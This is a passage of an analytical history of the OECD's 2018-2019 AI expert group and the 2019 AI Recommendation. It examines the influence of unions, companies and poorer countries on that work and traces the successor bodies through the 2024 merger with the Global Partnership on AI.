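The first result describes an AI system by what it does. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* divides a system into three parts. Sensors collect data from the environment, an "operational logic" interprets the data in light of given objectives and produces an output, and actuators use the output to change the environment. People can act as the sensors or the actuators, so a program that only advises an official can still count as an AI system. The 2019 Recommendation has a similar but shorter definition, describing an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives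 set by humans. According to the OECD, many later laws and technical standards built on its definition, which member countries revised in November 2023.

The lifecycle affects who has responsibilities under the Principles. The OECD's 2019 text divides it into four phases:

1. design, data and models, which includes planning the system, collecting data and building the model;
2. verification and validation;
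3. deployment;
4. operation and monitoring.

The Recommendation then defines "AI actors" as those who play an active role in this lifecycle, and addresses most of its principles to them. A company that buys a finished system and uses it on customers is therefore an AI actor, just like the developer. The customers are only "stakeholders", a wider category that includes everyone the system affects. The lifecycle work thus helped to decide whom the Principles would hold accountable.

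### How Min ran the discussions

There is little evidence of how Min chaired the meetings. TUAC's account of the first meeting, Chuo University's of the second and MIT's of the third do not mention him, and neither do the slides by Perset and Nishigata. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD director responsible for the work, told MIT News that AI was a "top three" policy priority for 2019 and 2020, and spoke about jobs and the OECD's plans for an AI observatory. Neither Min nor Jack Clark, OpenAI's member of the group, appears to have published an account of the meetings.

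It is therefore unclear how Min handled disagreements, or whether he steered the debate closely or left most of it to the Secretariat and the moderators. The World Privacy Forum's phrase "consensus principles" suggests that members looked for wording everyone could accept, but it describes the intended product, not the procedure. The Japanese members' presentations are the most detailed example of what anyone did at the meetings. They resemble delegates arguing for national positions in an intergovernmental committee, a setting Min knew well from the ITU and CDEP.

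## How the group's balance was judged, and what replaced it, 2019 to 2026

AIGO finished in February 2019 and handed its final document to CDEP, which Min also chaired. The committee used it to draft a Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. The Council adopted it on 22 May, at a meeting of ministers. In June the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation, according to the OECD.

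Non-government members lost much of their influence when the work passed from AIGO to CDEP. Trade unionists and company lobbyists had been members of AIGO on the same terms as diplomats, but only governments could block a text in CDEP. Most of the 13 invited experts lost more, because their invitation to AIGO did not give them a seat in CDEP. The 16 member countries without an expert in AIGO gained influence, because each could now block a consensus.

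### The unions' priorities and the 2019 text

The unions held two of the 55 seats, so their case is a useful test of what a small group of members could achieve. The table compares four of the priorities TUAC published after the first meeting with the text the Council adopted.

| TUAC's priority, autumn 2018 | Nearest wording in the 2019 Recommendation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A right of explanation | Information that lets people understand an outcome and, if it harms them, challenge it | Close, but not a right |
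| Humans in command of AI | "Capacity for human determination", as an example of a safeguard | Partial |
| Financed transition strategies for workers | A "fair transition", with training and support for displaced workers | Same aim, no funding |
| Collective bargaining | "Social dialogue" and "internationally recognised labour rights" | Not named |

The Recommendation comes closest to TUAC on explanation. It even goes beyond TUAC's short phrase, because it covers challenging an outcome as well as understanding it. But TUAC wanted a requirement, while the Recommendation only sets out what AI actors "should" do, in ways "appropriate to the context". The Recommendation may also cover collective bargaining indirectly. A government could read it into "internationally recognised labour rights", because the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, has counted collective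 bargaining among the fundamental rights at work since 1998.

Some of TUAC's other requests also have counterparts, including public investment in research and action against bias. Three have no counterpart: compulsory testing of AI systems, a union role in running training schemes, and a rule that robots must never be "humanised".

A match doesn't prove that the unions caused it. The preamble cites a 2016 statement by OECD labour ministers on resilient and inclusive labour markets, so some of the language on work had an official source older than AIGO. The European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018, included provisions on automated decisions (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, 2019). CSISAC had been asking for algorithmic transparency since 2017, and Germany's member of AIGO came from a labour ministry.

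The text includes something similar to what TUAC wanted where civil society, European law or labour ministers already supported it. It omits the demands that few others were likely to press, such as transition funds and a union role in training. This suggests that the unions did best when they had allies, though a demand can fail for reasons unrelated to who made it. Settling the question would require the successive drafts and a record of who proposed each change.

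### What companies achieved

American business was more confident of its influence. In July 2019, USCIB, which represents American companies, wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped the development of the AI Recommendation" through the expert group. It gave no example of a passage they had changed, and it had a reason to show its members that taking part was worthwhile. It also reported that delegates and stakeholders had "uniformly lauded" the Recommendation. At an OECD event in February 2020, Marc Rotenberg, from civil society, called the organisation "the right place to do this work".

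Some scholars agree that companies shaped such texts, but see this as a problem. McNeil's slides, *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*, list drafting committees and expert groups among the places where large technology companies steer the agenda. McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, argues that the companies adopt the language of rights while promoting a "market-centric" model and resisting binding law.

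Li, in a study of Google that McNeil dates to 2025, identifies three ways this could happen. Companies lend out their experts, who bring the companies' view of what is technically feasible into rules and standards. Companies' self-imposed rules spread through multilateral bodies. Companies also help define the terms in which everyone discusses the problem. In *Strategising imaginaries*, Mao, Richter and Katzenbach (2025) examined corporate documents from China, Germany and the United States between 2017 and 2023. They found companies shaping the debate with ideas such as "Trustworthy AI", a phrase that appears in the headings of both main sections of the Recommendation.

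None of this work traces a sentence of the 2019 text to a company's expert in AIGO. McNeil's clearest OECD examples are later, such as the AI Futures group of 2023 and a Business at OECD report of 2024. Li studied a single company. Mao and colleagues covered a period that runs well past 2019, so companies and governments may have picked up "trustworthy AI" from each other.

The seat counts also make corporate control unlikely, since BIAC nominated four of the 55 members and nine members in all worked for companies. But seats are a poor measure of influence in a group that seeks consensus, where one well-prepared member can matter more than several silent ones. Companies can also keep the same people on a subject for years. After AIGO, IBM's Barry O'Brien co-chaired an OECD group on trustworthy AI for two years, according to the OECD. He later chaired Business at OECD's AI steering group,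 and he also represented IBM while the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, developed its AI convention. Rotenberg and the unions' Christina Colclough also continued in OECD work, at least into 2020.

The Recommendation contains language that suits business. Its preamble calls for policy that preserves "economic incentives to innovate" and for trustworthiness to become a "competitive parameter". Yet CDEP had made the adoption of AI part of the group's purpose before any expert joined, and governments had their own industries to promote. Companies probably had a real influence on the text, but the evidence does not show how much.

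The OECD defends the process as "participatory in nature", with input from many sources throughout. It credits the experts' "substantive contributions" and their range of backgrounds. This is a fair description of how widely views were heard, but it doesn't show that the people who gave them had a part in the decisions. The OECD's account mentions consultation with other OECD bodies but none with the general public.

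### Poorer countries

Another criticism concerns the countries that had no part in the drafting. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) write that frameworks including the OECD AI Principles are gaining momentum "without the inclusion of most Global Majority countries". They use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. They argue that inclusion means helping to create an agreement, not just being invited to sign it afterwards.

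AIGO's membership list supports Okolo and Raji's argument, although they did not examine it. They count nine Global Majority countries that belong to the OECD or adhere to its Principles: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay. Of these, only Mexico had an expert in AIGO, though he co-moderated one of its two subgroups. Five of the other eight signed up to the Principles in May 2019, once the text was complete.

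When the G20 took up principles drawn from the OECD's text, it became harder to defend AIGO's membership on the grounds that the OECD was working for its own members and that nobody had to adhere. Daly and colleagues describe the OECD's members as mostly high-income economies. China belongs to the G20 but not to the OECD, and it had no expert in AIGO.

### The European Commission's expert group

The European Commission appointed a comparable body, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, three months before AIGO first met. The group dates from 14 June 2018 and had 52 members from civil society, universities and industry, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). It advised the Commission and proposed ethics guidelines for AI.

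Critics objected most to industry's share of the membership. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) repeats a figure of 50%. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a slightly lower share, with 26 of 56 members representing business. Of the rest, 21 were academics, six came from civil society organisations and three from public agencies. EUobserver counted 56 members rather than 52, perhaps because it included people who joined later.

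Company employees made up 16% of AIGO's members, compared with 46% of the European Commission's group. AIGO's share was smaller because government officials filled about half its seats. Civil society and the unions had almost the same share of both groups, about 11%, so a critic who wanted more civil society members had equal reason to complain about both.

The two groups did differ in how members got their seats. Thibault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation told EUobserver that the Commission had appointed its group and "we don't even know the criteria". His confederation struggled to get a seat, and got one only when an affiliated union gave up its place. A Commission spokesperson defended the selection, citing the members' range of disciplines and views and their geographical and gender balance. At the OECD, TUAC chose its own two experts, and the Secretariat invited only a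 quarter of the group, though it did not explain its choices.

The European members also talked about their disputes. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger led the work on "red lines", uses of AI that the EU should prohibit. He told EUobserver that the chair, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove the word "non-negotiable" and that industry members threatened to leave over it. The final document listed "critical concerns" instead. No AIGO member appears to have published a comparable complaint. AIGO may have had less conflict, or its many officials may have been less free to describe it.

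The text that AIGO's work led to also contained no prohibitions, so a large business bloc is not needed to explain their absence. CDEP's instruction to promote adoption and the need for every government to agree could have been enough.

### The Network of Experts, from 2020

CDEP liked the arrangement enough to repeat it on a larger scale. In July 2019 it agreed to create ONE AI, which first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020. According to the OECD (2020), ONE AI had members from 30 countries, compared with 23 in AIGO, along with the European Commission and the four stakeholder bodies. UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank also took part, and the Secretariat again invited further experts.

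The task had changed from proposing principles to helping governments and companies apply them, but many of the people were the same. Jim Kurose and Marko Grobelnik presented the results of AIGO's two subgroups, and Jack Clark, Carolyn Nguyen and Norberto Andrade were among the speakers.

Adam Murray of the US State Department, another former AIGO member, chaired ONE AI, while Yoichi Iida chaired CDEP. Nobody now had Min's double role, but the two bodies were only partly separate because Murray was also a US delegate to CDEP.

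Companies contributed both experts and data. At the same meeting, the OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, a website that tracks national policies and data on AI. Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn were among the partners supplying data. A count of seats would not include this kind of involvement, which resembles the use of technical resources that Li describes.

ONE AI later divided into specialised expert groups, some as large as AIGO. According to the OECD, the AI Futures group began in 2023 with 54 experts, and its three co-chairs came from a university, IBM and the German government. Business now had a formal leadership role, which it never had in AIGO, but none of the co-chairs represented a union or a civil society organisation.

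By 2024 the OECD had written down much of what it had left open in 2018. Besides limiting nominations, the terms of reference for ONE AI contain rules on several other points:

- **Chairing:** The Secretariat selects at least two co-chairs for each group after consulting member countries. It should seek a balance of government, business and civil society among them.
- **Agreement:** Co-chairs aim for full consensus, which means that nobody speaks against a proposal. They can accept "rough consensus" if more than half of the participants agree.
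- **Interests:** Experts must avoid conflicts of interest and use their own judgement, whatever the interests of the body that appointed them.
- **Renewal and costs:** Experts serve for a year at a time. The OECD does not pay them and normally does not cover travel.

The two Japanese professors who promoted their government's drafts in AIGO were not the kind of member the rule on interests describes. The rule is also hard to reconcile with a system in which governments and lobby groups nominate most of the experts. The rule on travel probably matters less than it would have in 2018, because the groups now meet mostly online.

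### The Working Party on AI Governance, from 2022

In early 2022 CDEP turned ONE AI's group on national AI policies into an official OECD body, the Working Party on AI Governance. Governments nominate its delegates, who are mainly the officials responsible for AI policy at home. According to the OECD, the four stakeholder bodies take part and can nominate people to the expert network, but the network only advises.

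The Working Party uses the abbreviation AIGO, so it is easy to confuse with the group that Min chaired. The OECD used "AIGO" for the experts of 2018 in an older version of its background note to the Recommendation. It calls them "the informal group" in the current version and uses "AIGO" for the Working Party. References to AIGO's work in 2018 or 2019 therefore mean the 55 experts, and references to its work since 2022 nearly always mean the government body. Someone who joined "AIGO" in 2023 had no part in preparing the original Principles.

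The Working Party also took over revising the principles. It prepared the 2024 report on how governments were applying the Recommendation, and the changes proposed as a result. Two of these changes affected TUAC's old priorities, one weakening them and the other strengthening them. AI actors should now explain the factors and logic behind an outcome "where feasible and useful", a qualification that the 2019 text did not have. But there should now also be ways for people to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

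### The merger with the Global Partnership on AI

The third successor, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), began outside the OECD's own structure. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in 2020. According to GPAI's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the partnership was to bring together experts from science, industry, trade unions and civil society with countries that shared the values of the OECD Principles. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France.

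That agreement was due to end in December 2023, and GPAI's members could not settle on a replacement. They extended it by six months and considered either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging with the OECD's work on AI. They chose the merger, which GPAI (2024) set out in a concept note. It took effect at a summit in New Delhi in July 2024, with 44 countries, according to the OECD's *Global AI Initiative Database*.

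The merged partnership, which kept GPAI's name, gives every member country the same rights, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. Ministers meet in a Council, while a Plenary of all members approves the work and admits new countries by consensus. Under the concept note, India and the Slovak Republic, which then chaired the Working Party, were to co-chair the Plenary for the rest of 2024. Serbia and a second country would follow in 2025, and members would choose the chair each year after that. Countries therefore take turns in a role previously held by a single official, such as Min.

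GPAI's and ONE AI's experts were to form a single community. Under the concept note, member countries can nominate experts, and the Secretariat can invite others to balance disciplines, stakeholder groups, regions and gender. The note does not mention nominations by the four stakeholder bodies, although the OECD's description of the Working Party still includes them.

In 2026, GPAI's members were 46 countries and the European Union, and it had more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Malta and Saudi Arabia were the newest members, and GPAI (2026) described wider membership as a way to bring in more national and regional perspectives. Eight of the 46 countries do not belong to the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Senegal is the only African member. Russia and the United Arab Emirates, which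 both had experts in AIGO, are not members, and neither is China.

GPAI answers part of the criticism about poorer countries, because India and Brazil now have the same vote on its work as the United States. But a new member must first adhere to the OECD's Recommendation, show that it can nominate qualified experts and pay €20,000 a year. It also had no part in writing the principles on which GPAI's work is based.

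Business, unions, civil society and the technical community attend the Council and the Plenary as observers. They can speak but take no part in decisions, much as they did in CDEP in 2019. They also have a role in the Steering Group, which prepares proposals for the Plenary, though the OECD's current description of that group lists only business and civil society of these four.

Civil society's work on another recent OECD text shows the limits of such access. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes two years of work with unions and other groups to strengthen guidance on how companies should check for harm from AI. OECD Watch was disappointed that the final text failed to identify many of the risks to people and the environment, but still found it useful.
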